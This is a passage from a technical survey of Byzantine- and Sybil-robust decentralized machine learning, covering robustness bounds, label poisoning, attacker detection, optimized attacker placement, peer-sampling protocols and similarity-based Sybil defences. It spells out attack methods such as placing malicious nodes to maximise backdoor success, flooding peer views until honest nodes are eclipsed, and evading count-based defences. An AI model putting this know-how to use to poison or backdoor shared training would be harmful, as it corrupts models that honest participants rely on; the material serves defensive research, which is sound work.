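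### Does the number of identities drop out?

He et al. call the total fraction of Byzantine nodes "irrelevant" in a decentralized network, and the theorems support this claim. The inequality $4b < \mu_2$ does not include the total number of Sybils. For example, if each of 99 honest nodes has one Sybil neighbour, the bound is the same whether they all share a single Sybil or each have a different one.

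But something has to keep $b$, the limit on Byzantine neighbours, low. El Mrini and colleagues note that if attackers choose their own positions, $b$ has to equal the total number of Byzantine nodes, because all of them may connect to one victim. The condition then depends on the total number of attackers again. If puzzles limit the attacker to 20 Sybils and nothing limits where they connect, the practical rule needs $\mu_2 > 80$, and by the cut bound every honest node would need at least 80 honest neighbours. Capping degree at 8 keeps $b$ from exceeding 8, but the condition already fails at $b = 2$.

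Honest nodes also need to know $b$, because it sets the clipping threshold. The guarantee is void if they underestimate $b$, and they clip each other if they overestimate it. A node with eight neighbours that prepares for four Sybils uses the smallest of the eight distances as its threshold, so its model barely changes. El Mrini and colleagues say this is why fixed-graph methods lose so much performance when they have to allow for the worst-case positions of attackers in the graph.

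Sybils can also lower $\mu_2$. In earlier experiments, researchers usually built the honest subgraph first and then attached the attackers, so the attackers could not weaken it. When El Mrini and colleagues generated one random graph for all nodes, the honest subgraph was not always connected well enough for the theory to apply. In an open network, Sybils that join early take up places that later honest participants would have filled.

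Edge weights are a partial remedy. Gaucher and colleagues recommend Metropolis–Hastings weights, $w_{ij} = 1/(\max(d_i, d_j) + 1)$, where $d_i$ is node $i$'s degree. Each node can calculate these from the degrees its neighbours report, and a Sybil that misreports its degree still gets a weight of at most $1/(d_i + 1)$. The bound limits the weight of each Sybil but not the number of Sybils, and each additional Sybil neighbour raises $d_i$, which may reduce the weight of the node's honest edges.

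The robustness bound does not depend on the total number of identities if an outside mechanism limits how many Sybils are connected to each honest node and the honest nodes are well connected without them.

### Attackers who can only mislabel data

All these bounds assume that attackers can send anything. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers only label poisoning, in which malicious nodes train on wrong labels but otherwise follow the protocol, including the averaging. Under this assumption, plain weighted averaging has an error floor that does not depend on the graph.

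The proof relies on mixing weights that sum to one over what each node receives and over what it sends. Averaging with such weights preserves the mean of all the models, including the poisoned ones, so the mean changes only through the average of all nodes' gradients. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the nodes is poisoned, and wrong labels can shift a gradient by at most $A$ from the honest average, the average over all nodes differs from the honest average by at most $\alpha A$. The resulting error floor is of order $\alpha^2A^2$. The graph affects only how fast the nodes agree. For a simple linear classifier, $A$ is finite whatever the labels are. When honest nodes hold very different data, $A$ is about as large as $\xi$, the greatest distance between one honest node's gradient and the honest average.

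Robust rules depend on the worst neighbourhood instead. Let $\alpha_{\max}$ be the largest share of poisoned models among any honest node's inputs, including its own. Peng and colleagues consider robust rules, such as the trimmed mean, that output the honest value whenever a majority of inputs agree on it. They prove that when $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size, the floor for these rules is at least of order $\alpha_{\max}^2\xi^2$, compared with $\alpha^2\xi^2$ for the weighted mean. Averaging is then better if the share of attackers is smaller in the whole network than in the worst neighbourhood.

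The experiments used ten nodes, one of them poisoned, and tested them on handwritten digits and on photographs in 100 classes. When each node held its own classes, averaging was the best method or among the best on all three graphs tested, including one where the poisoned node separated the honest nodes from each other. When all nodes had similar data, the robust rules did as well as averaging or better.

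The number of identities matters again for Sybils. At $\varphi = 1$ with a cap of 8, the attacker needs 13 Sybils, or 11.6% of all nodes. An honest node with one honest neighbour and one Sybil neighbour has a poisoned share of one third. Ignoring constants, the floor for averaging is then about eight times lower than for a robust rule. If the attacker instead uses 99 Sybils with one edge each, $\alpha$ rises to one half while $\alpha_{\max}$ stays at one third, so the robust rule has the lower floor. Sybils connected only to other Sybils also count towards $\alpha$ because honest averaging passes their models on, whereas robust gossip can ignore them.

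It is also hard to justify assuming that attackers who write their own software will only use wrong labels. A Sybil can move a plain average anywhere by sending a single arbitrary model instead of a trained one. The result is most useful for studying real participants with bad data, or as a warning that a defence that beats averaging against label flipping in experiments on one graph may lose to it on another.

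### Removing attackers instead of limiting them

Another way to avoid the error floor is to identify the attackers and disconnect them. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, propose a method with three phases:

1. The nodes train for a while with an existing robust rule, until the honest models are close together.
2. Each node computes two gradients on separate halves of a reserved dataset and sends both to its neighbours. The neighbours use them to decide whom to disconnect.
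3. Training continues with ordinary averaging over the remaining connections, with a correction for the fact that one node may have dropped another that still listens to it.

In the second phase, node $i$ computes a robust estimate $\hat{g}$ of the typical gradient from the first halves, and then scores each neighbour $j$ by

$$S_{ij} = (g_j^{(1)} - \hat{g})^\top\, \Omega\, (g_j^{(2)} - \hat{g})$$

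where $\Omega$ is a scaling matrix. An honest neighbour's two gradients differ from the typical one only by independent noise, so its score is about as likely to be negative as positive. If a neighbour's data come from a different distribution, both gradients deviate in the same direction and the score is high. The negative scores therefore show how many honest neighbours probably have high scores by chance. If five neighbours score above 3 and one scores below $-3$, about one in five of the high scores is probably a false alarm. The node picks the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate within a chosen level, 20% in the experiments.

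If the test finds every attacker and leaves the honest nodes connected, training converges with no error floor, at the best rate possible without attackers. The condition $2b < \mu_2$ no longer applies, and the final phase needs only a connected honest subgraph.

The method avoids the floor by assuming that all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution. The lower bounds depend on honest nodes with unusual data looking like attackers, which this assumption rules out. For the case where data differ, Ruan and colleagues recently proved that the standard upper bound on the floor is tight for every value of the robustness coefficient $\kappa$. In the example network, where some nodes hold almost no data from certain classes, the test would tend to disconnect the nodes with the rarest data.

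Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 150 nodes, 20% of them malicious, and connected each pair with 50% probability, so a node had about 75 neighbours. On handwritten digits, one attack reduced the accuracy of the robust rule IOS to 10.9%. Accuracy was 97.4% when nodes used IOS only for the first phase and then disconnected the suspects. Under the same attack, the method raised BALANCE's accuracy only from 97.2% to 97.3%. The detection test found practically all attackers, but between 4% and 40% of the neighbours it removed were honest. In separate experiments on synthetic data, it began to miss attackers in some runs once they made up 30% of the nodes.

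The theory is for much larger networks than these. One of its conditions for keeping the honest nodes connected is that $4(\ln m)^3/((m-1)p)$ is below 1, where $m$ is the number of honest nodes and $p$ is the chance that two are connected. In the experiment, this value is about 7. A threshold based on counting negative scores would also be very coarse for a node with eight neighbours.

The test happens only once, after 30 or 100 of the 500 training rounds in the image experiments. A Sybil that trains honestly until then gives its neighbours no reason to disconnect it. After the test, the neighbours use ordinary averaging, which offers no protection. Repeating the test would shorten the time a Sybil has to attack after passing, but a Sybil that is caught can return under a new identity.

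## Choice of position and randomly drawn neighbours

The bounds for fixed graphs depend on the largest number of malicious neighbours that any honest node has, and an attacker who chooses its positions can make that number large. Position also determines how fast a poisoned model reaches everyone else. In a ring of 20 nodes, if four malicious nodes sit side by side, only two honest nodes have a malicious neighbour, and the most distant honest nodes are eight steps away. If the four are evenly spaced, eight honest nodes have a malicious neighbour, and no honest node is more than two steps from one.

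The distance matters because every honest node along the path retrains the model on clean data. Gabrielli and Tolomei tracked a backdoor through a ring network and found that it survived only up to some number of hops from its source.

Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, placed 3 attackers among 60 nodes, either at random or at well-connected nodes. When the models had reached about 90% accuracy on clean images, the backdoor worked roughly twice as often with well-connected attackers as with randomly placed ones. At 97% accuracy, it almost always worked, wherever the attackers were. Position seems to affect the speed of this attack more than its final success rate. An attacker that saw only a fifth of the network still reached 98% success, compared with 99% for one that saw all of it.

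### Spreading the attack edges

Werthenbach and Pouwelse give their attacker two aims. It keeps its attack edges far apart, so that no honest node can easily compare two Sybils, and it keeps every honest node close to some attack edge. Finding the best positions resembles a covering problem that is NP-hard, so they use a shortcut:

1. Every honest node gets $\lfloor\varphi\rfloor$ attack edges, where $\varphi$ is the attack edge density.
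2. A clustering algorithm, K-medoids, divides the honest nodes into as many groups as there are edges left over, and the most central node of each group gets one more.
3. The attacker shares out all these edges among its Sybils without exceeding the cap on degree.

At $\varphi = 0.1$ in the example network, the algorithm picks ten central nodes. At $\varphi = 1$ there is no choice to make, because no edges are left over.

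This placement is designed to defeat defences that look for similar Sybils. It would be a poor choice against a median, where the attacker gains most by concentrating its edges until it has a majority at some nodes.

### The Byzantine Placement Influence score

Gabrielli and Tolomei wanted a criterion that works on any graph. Their Byzantine Placement Influence (BPI) score measures how much of the honest nodes' models comes from malicious nodes over $T$ rounds of plain averaging. Let $W$ be the matrix of averaging weights, $B$ the set of malicious nodes and $H$ the set of honest ones. Then

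$$\Phi_T = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\sum_{k \in B}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (W^t)_{ik}$$

The entry $(W^t)_{ik}$ is the weight with which node $k$'s model reaches node $i$ after exactly $t$ averaging steps, along all possible routes.

Four nodes in a line, numbered 1 to 4, are enough to see how it works. With Metropolis–Hastings weights, each edge has weight 1/3, so the end nodes give their own models a weight of 2/3 and the middle nodes give theirs 1/3:

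$$W = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose node 2 is malicious. After one step, its model has a weight of 1/3 at node 1 and 1/3 at node 3. After two steps, the weights are 3/9 at node 1, 2/9 at node 3 and 1/9 at node 4. These add up to 4/3, and dividing by the three honest nodes gives $\Phi_2 = 0.44$. The same calculation for other placements gives:

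| Malicious nodes | $\Phi_1$ | $\Phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

Nodes 2 and 3 are the best choices individually but not as a pair, because part of their influence falls on each other. Nodes 1 and 3 do better because they surround node 2. Adding node 1 to node 2 lowers the score, since it removes one of the honest nodes that node 2 was influencing. Rankings that score each node separately, for example by degree, do not account for these interactions.

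In a connected network, $W^t$ approaches a matrix in which every entry is $1/n$. With $m$ attackers among $n$ nodes, each later round adds about $m/n$ to the score, wherever the attackers are. A good position therefore gives them an early advantage that stops growing, which fits what Syros and colleagues measured.

There are about 2.1 million ways to choose 5 nodes out of 50, so Gabrielli and Tolomei build the set step by step, adding whichever node raises the score most. Once they have enough nodes, they swap single nodes for as long as a swap raises the score.

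### Fifty nodes on six kinds of graph

The test of the score used 50 nodes, 5 of them malicious, over 30 rounds of training on handwritten digits. All nodes had similar data and used plain averaging. In the untargeted attack, the malicious nodes all added the same random vector to their models, with a length 64 times that of the attacker's own model at the start. In the backdoor attack, they trained on images that had a small white square and were labelled as zeros. The table compares random placement with the placement found by swapping.

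| Graph | Accuracy loss, random | Accuracy loss, optimized | Backdoor success, random | Backdoor success, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten small cliques | 18.2 points | 21.2 points | 38.6% | 44.0% |
| Dragonfly (ten cliques, more links between them) | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Scale-free (a few hubs) | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Five communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27.2% | 64.7% |
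| Core and periphery | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0% | 60.6% |
| Random geometric (nearby points joined) | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3% | 48.9% |

Placement hardly matters on the first two graphs, where all positions are much alike, and the differences on the dragonfly graph are within the noise of five runs. On graphs with hubs or a core, choosing positions roughly doubles or triples the success of the backdoor. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (2024) likewise found that, in networks with hubs, the non-random placement it tested usually did more harm than random placement.

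An attacker can do nearly as well on a scale-free graph by taking the nodes with the highest degree, which gave a backdoor success rate of 49.6%. On the random geometric graph, the same rule gave 29.3%, slightly worse than chance. The example network belongs to this second family, and a cap on degree would make degree an even poorer guide there. Keeping attackers far apart, as the earlier method MaxSpAN-FL does, was the best strategy on the dragonfly graph, at 46.0%, but reached only 34.3% on the scale-free graph.

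The untargeted attack is a weak test of robust rules, since any filter based on distance would reject a model shifted that far. Gabrielli and Tolomei therefore also tested BALANCE, a rule that accepts only models close to the node's own. They took two 20-node graphs from BALANCE's original evaluation, with four attackers each, and changed only which nodes were malicious. Backdoor success rose from 39.2% to 99.8% on a random graph and from 16.0% to 82.4% on a ring. In some cases BALANCE did worse than plain averaging.

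However, the comparison used a very permissive version of BALANCE. A node accepted models whose distance from its own model was up to 150% of that model's length at first and 91% at the end, whereas the default limits reported earlier fall from 30% to 11%. An all-zero model is at a distance of exactly 100%, so it would have been accepted for the first four fifths of training. Neighbours' models also got 75% of the weight instead of half. The comparison shows that a favourable placement can make a defence look much better than it is, but it does not show how BALANCE would perform with its default settings.

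### Captured participants and added Sybils

All these attackers capture existing participants, which can also cut honest nodes off from each other. If node 2 in the line of four is malicious, node 1 has no honest route to nodes 3 and 4. A Sybil that connects to node 2 leaves the line intact and has only one edge. Its weight at node 2 is 1/4, which averaged over the four honest nodes gives $\Phi_1 = 0.06$, compared with 0.22 for capturing node 2.

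Metropolis–Hastings weights penalize high-degree nodes, but an attacker who can create identities freely can avoid the penalty by spreading its edges over many Sybils. Suppose nothing caps a Sybil's degree, and one Sybil connects to all 99 honest nodes in the example network. If it reports its degree truthfully, each honest node gives it a weight of only 1/100. If the attacker instead uses 99 Sybils with one edge each, an honest node with eight neighbours gives its Sybil a weight of 1/9, about eleven times as much.

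Syros and colleagues mention Sybils as an easy way into an open network, but under their placement rules the attacker chooses among nodes that already have good connections. To place Sybils with the BPI score, an attacker would have to keep the honest graph fixed and search over possible attack edges. Gabrielli and Tolomei suggest restricting the search to feasible placements, for example by limiting the number of malicious nodes around each honest one.

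### Drawing new neighbours every round

If neighbours change at random in every round, no position is worth choosing. In Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL), the method by El Mrini and colleagues, an honest node does the following in each round:

1. It computes a gradient on its own data, averages it with its earlier gradients (momentum), and updates its model.
2. It draws $s$ other nodes uniformly at random from the whole network.
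3. It requests their current models.
4. It combines these with its own model, using a robust rule set for $\hat{b}$ bad inputs.

In the original version of epidemic learning, nodes pushed their models to random recipients, which is dangerous because a recipient has no control over who sends to it. Suppose the example network has 13 Sybils and every honest node contacts eight others per round. If nodes push, an honest node receives about seven honest models, but all 13 Sybils can send to every node in every round, so Sybils supply about 13 of its 21 inputs. If nodes instead pull, each requests models from eight random nodes, of which 0.94 on average are Sybils, and the Sybils cannot raise that number.

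El Mrini and colleagues acknowledge that pulling lets a malicious node delay its answer and hold up the node waiting for it. Their model rules this out by assuming that honest nodes always answer promptly, so a late answer identifies an attacker. They leave networks with slow honest nodes as an open problem. They also assume that any node can reach any other equally easily, which does not hold in networks where connections come from friendships or physical proximity.

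### Counting the attackers in a draw

The number of attackers in a draw follows a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red balls in a handful from an urn. With $b$ attackers among $n$ nodes, the probability of drawing exactly $k$ is

$$P(k) = \binom{b}{k}\binom{n-1-b}{s-k} \bigg/ \binom{n-1}{s}$$

With 13 Sybils, 99 honest nodes and $s = 8$, an honest node draws five or more Sybils, a majority of its nine inputs, about once in 2,160 draws. The honest nodes make 19,800 draws over 200 rounds, so this should happen about nine times. On a fixed graph with a cap of eight neighbours per node, the same 13 Sybils have 104 attack edges, enough to hold a majority at 20 honest nodes throughout training. If each node draws 15 others instead of eight, the expected number of draws in which Sybils supply at least half the inputs falls to 0.3 over the 200 rounds.

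El Mrini and colleagues call the sampled fraction $\hat{b}/(s+1)$ the *effective adversarial fraction*. It can be far higher than the true share of attackers because it describes the worst draw of the whole run. For 100 nodes, 10 attackers, 15 draws and 200 rounds, they simulate all the draws and get $\hat{b} = 7$, which gives an effective fraction of 44%. This is consistent with the formula above, which gives a chance of about 3% that any honest node ever draws eight or more attackers.

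### The sample-size lemma

How many nodes must each node draw? Let $T$ be the number of rounds, $|H|$ the number of honest nodes, and $p$ the required probability that no draw exceeds $\hat{b}$. Write $\beta$ for the attackers' share of all nodes, $b/n$, and $c$ for the larger of $3/\beta$ and $4/(1-2\beta)^2$. The main lemma in the paper then asks for

$$s \ge 2 + \big\lceil c\,\ln\big(4|H|T/(1-p)\big) \big\rceil$$

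A sample of this size is large enough that some $\hat{b}$ leaves every draw with an honest majority and keeps the effective fraction within a constant multiple of $\beta$. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. At an attacker share of 10%, making the network ten times as large adds 69 draws per node.

A second lemma, in the appendix, gives a tighter condition:

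$$s \ge \frac{\ln(T|H|/(1-p))}{D(\hat{b}/s,\ b/(n-1))}, \qquad D(x,y) = x\ln\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}$$

The function $D$ measures how far apart two probabilities are. The table evaluates both conditions for 100,000 nodes, 200 rounds and $p = 99\%$. The last column comes directly from the probabilities of the individual draws.

| Attackers | Main lemma | Tighter condition, for an honest majority | Direct calculation |
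|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 683 | 42 | 34 |
| 30% | 564 | 242 | about 205 |
| 45% | 8,884 | 4,144 | about 3,500 |

The main lemma requires more draws when the attacker share $\beta$ is 10% than when it is 30%. Its second guarantee keeps the attacker share in even the unluckiest sample proportionate to the true share, which takes a larger sample when attackers are rare. As $\beta$ approaches one half, the term $4/(1-2\beta)^2$ dominates and the required number of draws grows rapidly.

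The main lemma is useless in a small network because it requires more draws than there are nodes. With 99 honest nodes and the same settings, it requires 479 draws when 10% of all nodes are dishonest, 400 at 30% and 6,356 at 45%, in networks of 110, about 141 and 180 nodes. El Mrini and colleagues recommend choosing $s$ by simulation in practice.

Their convergence proof requires more than an honest majority. It limits the robustness coefficient $\kappa$ to one sixth. Because $\kappa$ is at least $\hat{b}/(s+1-2\hat{b})$ for any rule, the effective fraction must be below one eighth. The proof therefore cannot cover attacker shares of 30% or 45%, however many nodes each node draws. At 10%, this tighter condition requires each node to draw about 6,600 of 100,000 nodes, even with the best possible rule.

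### What the experiments add

The experiments suggest that the method also works well in settings the proof does not cover. With the 100 nodes above, accuracy on handwritten digits stayed very high under three standard attacks, even though the effective fraction was 44%. On small colour photographs, with 20 nodes, 3 of them attackers, accuracy was close to 75% with six draws per round and no higher when each node drew all 19 others.

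El Mrini and colleagues also compared RPEL with robust gossip on fixed random graphs that exchanged the same number of models per round. RPEL did better, most clearly when each node had few connections, and consistently so for the worst-performing honest node. A fixed graph can leave one node with bad neighbours throughout training, whereas random draws spread bad neighbours across the nodes.

Their largest test simulates only the draws, not training. In five runs with 100,000 nodes, 10,000 of them malicious, they report that drawing 30 neighbours per round kept an honest majority at every honest node for 200 rounds. By direct calculation, each run has about a 6% chance of at least one draw with a malicious majority, so five runs would usually show none. One such draw among 18 million would probably do little harm to an average, but the theorem does not allow it.

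### What free identities do to a uniform draw

A uniform draw gives every identity the same chance, not every person. On a fixed graph, a Sybil has to get an honest node to accept a connection. Under RPEL, honest nodes come to the Sybils, so a cap on degree no longer restrains them and only their number counts. With 99 honest nodes and 15 draws per round:

| Sybils | Share of all nodes | Sybils in an average draw | Draws in which Sybils supply at least half of the 16 inputs |
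|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 1.5 | 1 in 430,000 |
| 50 | 33.6% | 5.1 | 1 in 12 |
| 99 | 50% | 7.5 | about 1 in 2 |
| 891 | 90% | 13.5 | nearly all |

Drawing more nodes helps against 50 Sybils but not against 99, since a larger sample only brings each draw closer to the true share.

Random drawing works well with a limit on identities. If puzzles restrict the attacker to 20 Sybils, drawing 15 neighbours per round still gives about ten bad draws in 200 rounds. With 30 neighbours, the chance of even one bad draw in those rounds is about 0.03%. On a fixed graph, the same 20 Sybils could all connect to one victim, and the bound would have to allow for that.

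### Drawing from a list that nobody has

In a large open network, no node has a complete list of members to draw from. Peer-sampling protocols instead give each node a small *view*, a set of identifiers that it keeps refreshing. *RAPTEE* (2022) describes a typical exchange, in which two nodes swap half of their views and the node that started the exchange includes its own identifier.

Even without an attacker, such views are not uniform samples at first. *PeerSwap* (2024) points out that a node's neighbours remain strongly correlated with its initial ones during the first exchanges, and that the quality of the samples is unknown unless the convergence time is known. The hypergeometric formula, however, assumes uniform draws from the start.

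The protocols also depend on cooperation, which *SecureCyclon* (2023) identifies as why malicious nodes can bias them so easily. If a malicious node answers every request with a list of other malicious nodes, these soon fill the views of honest nodes, which in the extreme case results in an eclipse attack.

### Brahms and Basalt

Brahms, a 2008 protocol, resists this flooding with a memory unaffected by how often an identifier arrives. Each slot has its own random hash function, which maps each identifier to a fixed but unpredictable number. The slot keeps the identifier with the lowest number so far. If A, B and C hash to 0.31, 0.72 and 0.05, the slot keeps C, even if A arrives another million times. Once a node has received every identifier, each slot holds a uniform random choice among them.

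A Brahms node fills only part of its view from this memory. It takes the rest from identifiers other nodes recently pushed to it and from views it pulled, and attackers can bias both. A newer protocol, AUPE, tries to correct the bias by counting how often each identifier has appeared and accepting it with a probability inversely proportional to its count.

Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Reveillere (2026), in *Hopper*, show how a patient attacker gets around the counter. Its nodes behave normally until every identifier has a count of about $c$, then start to flood. If an honest identifier now appears $\lambda$ times per round and a malicious one $\gamma$ times as often, the ratio of their counts after $\Delta$ rounds is

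$$\frac{c + \gamma\lambda\Delta}{c + \lambda\Delta}$$

With $c = 1000$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 10$, the ratio after 20 rounds is only 1.18, so the counter barely reflects that malicious identifiers are arriving ten times as often. In an emulated network of 1,000 nodes, 20% of them malicious, the attack began after 10,000 rounds without one. The malicious share of honest nodes' views jumped to about 68% and was still above 20% another 10,000 rounds later. A robust rule that relies on an honest majority would fail at once. Hopper, the protocol proposed in the same paper, periodically shrinks old counts and recovers faster.

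Basalt applies the hash idea to the whole view and gives each slot a new hash function from time to time. It guarantees that an honest node is very unlikely to become isolated, even if attackers can send unlimited messages. This is enough for spreading a message, which needs only one honest route. Belal, Maouche and colleagues (2025) argue in *GRANITE* that learning needs more, because robust aggregation requires a limit on malicious neighbours in every round and Basalt limits them only on average.

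### GRANITE

GRANITE adds a complete history to this scheme. Each node remembers every identifier it has ever received and refills its view from that history with fresh hash functions. In the worst case, the history contains all $B$ malicious identifiers from the beginning, while honest ones arrive gradually at a rate $\alpha$. If the node starts with $C(0)$ honest identifiers, the expected malicious share of its view after $t$ rounds is at most

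$$B(t) = \frac{B}{B + |H| - (|H| - C(0))\,e^{-\alpha t/|H|}}$$

Belal and colleagues used 300 nodes and views of 20 identifiers. With 30 malicious nodes and 30 initial identifiers, 27 of them honest, their formula for the rate gives $\alpha \approx 13$. The bound then falls from 53% initially to about 14% after 20 rounds and 11% after 50, close to the malicious nodes' true share of 10%.

Each node uses $B(t)$ to decide how many models to treat as suspicious in that round. At $B(t) = 10\%$ and a permitted failure rate of one in a thousand, the rule gives 12 out of 20 models. This is very cautious, since the binomial distribution gives seven if each slot is malicious independently with probability 10%, as the analysis assumes.

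In the experiments, the malicious nodes flooded the network and sent poisoned models at the same time. GRANITE came close to attack-free performance in most settings with up to 30% malicious nodes, although one of its two main aggregation rules did poorly on a dataset of shopping records. Basalt performed comparably with 10% malicious nodes if nodes discarded all but one of the models they received. With 30%, it failed even under that rule. Under one attack, the F1 score on handwritten digits fell from 67% to 0.1% within 16 rounds. After 40 rounds, about 60% of the honest nodes were outside the largest group whose members could all still reach each other.

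The early rounds remain vulnerable to poisoning. Belal and colleagues accept this because training can recover from untargeted poisoning once the malicious share has fallen. They did not test backdoors, which may persist because honest data do not contradict them.

### New names instead of repeated ones

These protocols remove the benefit of repeating an identifier, but they don't protect against new identifiers. Each hash-based slot samples uniformly from all the distinct identifiers a node has received, so a new Sybil is as likely to be chosen as an honest node. If the attacker in the 300-node example registers 2,700 more identities, the malicious share of honest views tends to 91% instead of 10%, and the new identities stay in the nodes' permanent history.

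The designers therefore assume that attackers cannot create Sybils freely. Belal and colleagues put Sybil attacks out of scope and treat the number of malicious nodes as known. *RAPTEE* describes Brahms as a protocol for networks with Sybil attacks, but Mukam and colleagues note that it relies on computational puzzles or similar rate limits to stop attackers from creating Sybils.

*Foiling Sybils with HAPS in Permissionless Systems* instead proposes sampling peers by network address, which is scarcer than a name. Suppose a node first draws a block of internet addresses at random and then a participant within that block. If 99 honest nodes are spread over 60 blocks and an attacker runs 1,000 Sybils in five others, the Sybils get on average 5 of 65 draws, or 7.7%, instead of the 91% they would get if the node drew directly from all participants. To get a larger share, the attacker needs addresses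 in more blocks, which is easy for someone who controls hijacked home computers all over the world. The method also disadvantages honest participants who share a block. For example, 20 students on one university network would share a single block's chance of being drawn.

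## Defences that assume Sybils resemble each other

Limits on identities, connections and position apply regardless of which models the Sybils send, but those models may also reveal which nodes are Sybils. An attacker who runs fifty nodes for one purpose will probably train them all on one poisoned dataset, so the fifty models should be very similar. A defence that looks for this similarity doesn't need to limit the number of Sybils. Extra Sybils even make detection easier, because each one adds another similar model to compare.

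### Opposite assumptions about similarity

Krum and the median assume that honest models resemble each other, so they favour models that lie close together and ignore outliers. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) point out in *ProDiGy* that defences against Sybils instead treat close similarity as a possible sign of collusion.

Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how similar the nodes' data is. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) notes that honest updates cluster tightly when nodes have similar data and spread out when they don't. When updates are spread out, robust aggregation rules can mistake honest nodes for attackers.

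In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2020) tested MultiKrum with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and Sybils that all held the same 1s labelled as 7s. They gave MultiKrum the exact number of Sybils, but it still removed honest clients because the honest updates varied more than the Sybils' updates did.

Attackers also have a tactical reason to send similar models. *XFED* describes how colluding attackers usually craft one malicious update together and all submit it with little or no variation, because coordinated updates get past robust aggregation rules more easily than individual ones. An attack built to beat Krum may therefore be easy for a similarity-based defence to detect.

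### FoolsGold on three nodes

Fung and colleagues built FoolsGold for training through a server. An update here is the change that a client's training makes to the global model. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It adds each client's new update to the sum of that client's earlier updates. The sum is the client's history.
2. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of histories, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client.
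3. It pardons clients that merely resemble a Sybil. If $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies client $i$'s similarity to client $j$ by $v_i/v_j$.
4. It gives each client a trust value $\alpha_i$, which is 1 minus the client's highest remaining similarity, and divides all these values by the largest one.
5. It turns each value into a weight, $\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5$, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1.
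6. It multiplies each client's new update by its weight and adds the results to the global model.

Take two Sybils and one honest client, and a model with two parameters:

| Client | Round 1 | Round 2 | History | Highest similarity | Trust, rescaled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil A | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Sybil B | (0, 3) | (4, 0) | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.044 | 0 |
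| Honest | (2, −1) | (2, −2) | (4, −3) | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |

In each round, the Sybils' updates are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. Only the histories show that both Sybils are pushing the same way. The coordinate-wise median of the three histories is (4, 3), which is Sybil B's history.

Pardoning lowers the honest client's similarity from 0.28 to 0.08, but the client would have received full weight anyway. Pardoning matters more in a larger group. Suppose an honest client has a similarity of 0.7 to a Sybil whose own highest similarity is 0.96, and some other client resembles nobody. The honest client's weight would be 0 without pardoning and 0.46 with it.

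Step 5 is there because the small weights of many Sybils add up. If each Sybil kept a weight of 0.044, 990 Sybils would have a total weight of 43, more than four times that of ten honest clients. With the default setting, a client gets no weight if its similarity after pardoning is above about 0.62, and full weight if it is below about 0.38. These thresholds also assume that at least one client resembles no other client.

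FoolsGold can also compare only the parameters that matter most to the model's output, which it identifies by their size in the last layer.

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on handwritten digits, faces, network traffic and product reviews. On the digits, it stopped 990 Sybils from overpowering ten honest clients. With five Sybils, the attack succeeded on at most about 1% of the targeted images, whether or not the honest clients' data overlapped. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, who had no other Sybil to resemble. Most of these runs compared only the clients' current updates, not their past ones. In a separate test with very noisy updates, including past updates in the comparison stopped an attack that otherwise succeeded.

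### No common starting point

In federated learning with a server, every client begins the round from the same global model, so the server can compute a client's update by subtracting that model from the one the client returns. In decentralized learning, each node begins from its own average, which its neighbours never receive. If a node sends the value 12, its neighbours cannot determine whether it started at 11 and moved up or started at 14 and moved down.

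Werthenbach and Pouwelse explain that asking nodes to report their starting models does not help. A Sybil can train a poisoned model $m$, invent a starting model $r$, and report the update $m - r$. If each Sybil invents a different $r$, their updates look diverse even though they all spread the same poisoned model.

SybilWall therefore compares models instead of updates. Node $i$'s history after round $T$ is the sum of all the models it has sent:

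$$h_i^T = \sum_{t=0}^{T} w_i^t$$

A history of trained models is a poorer record of a node's behaviour than a history of updates, because a trained model consists largely of the average from which the node started. The history therefore reflects the neighbours' models as well as the node's own training. Werthenbach and Pouwelse acknowledge this and would prefer to use updates if nodes could verify the starting models.

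### Gossiping about distant nodes

When $\varphi = 1$, an honest node has only one Sybil neighbour and nothing to compare it with. SybilWall deals with this by passing histories along the network. In each round, a node does the following:

1. It receives two signed histories from each neighbour: the neighbour's own, and that of some other node.
2. It stores them in a local database, replacing older histories of the same nodes.
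3. It computes FoolsGold's weights from all the histories it has, including those of nodes it is not connected to.
4. It averages its direct neighbours' models with these weights and includes its own model at full weight.
5. It trains the result on its own data and adds the new model to its own history.
6. For each neighbour, it draws one stored history at random and sends it together with its own.

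The draw in step 6 favours nearby nodes. A history that has travelled $d$ steps gets a weight proportional to $e^{-0.8d}$, so each extra step makes it less than half as likely to be chosen. Nodes don't need to send their current model separately, because it is the difference between their last two histories. A message is thus about twice as large as in plain gossip. A node that has been offline must wait one extra round to get two consecutive histories from each neighbour.

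The signatures prevent an attacker from altering an honest node's history in transit. Without them, the attacker could make two honest nodes look alike, which would draw suspicion away from its Sybils.

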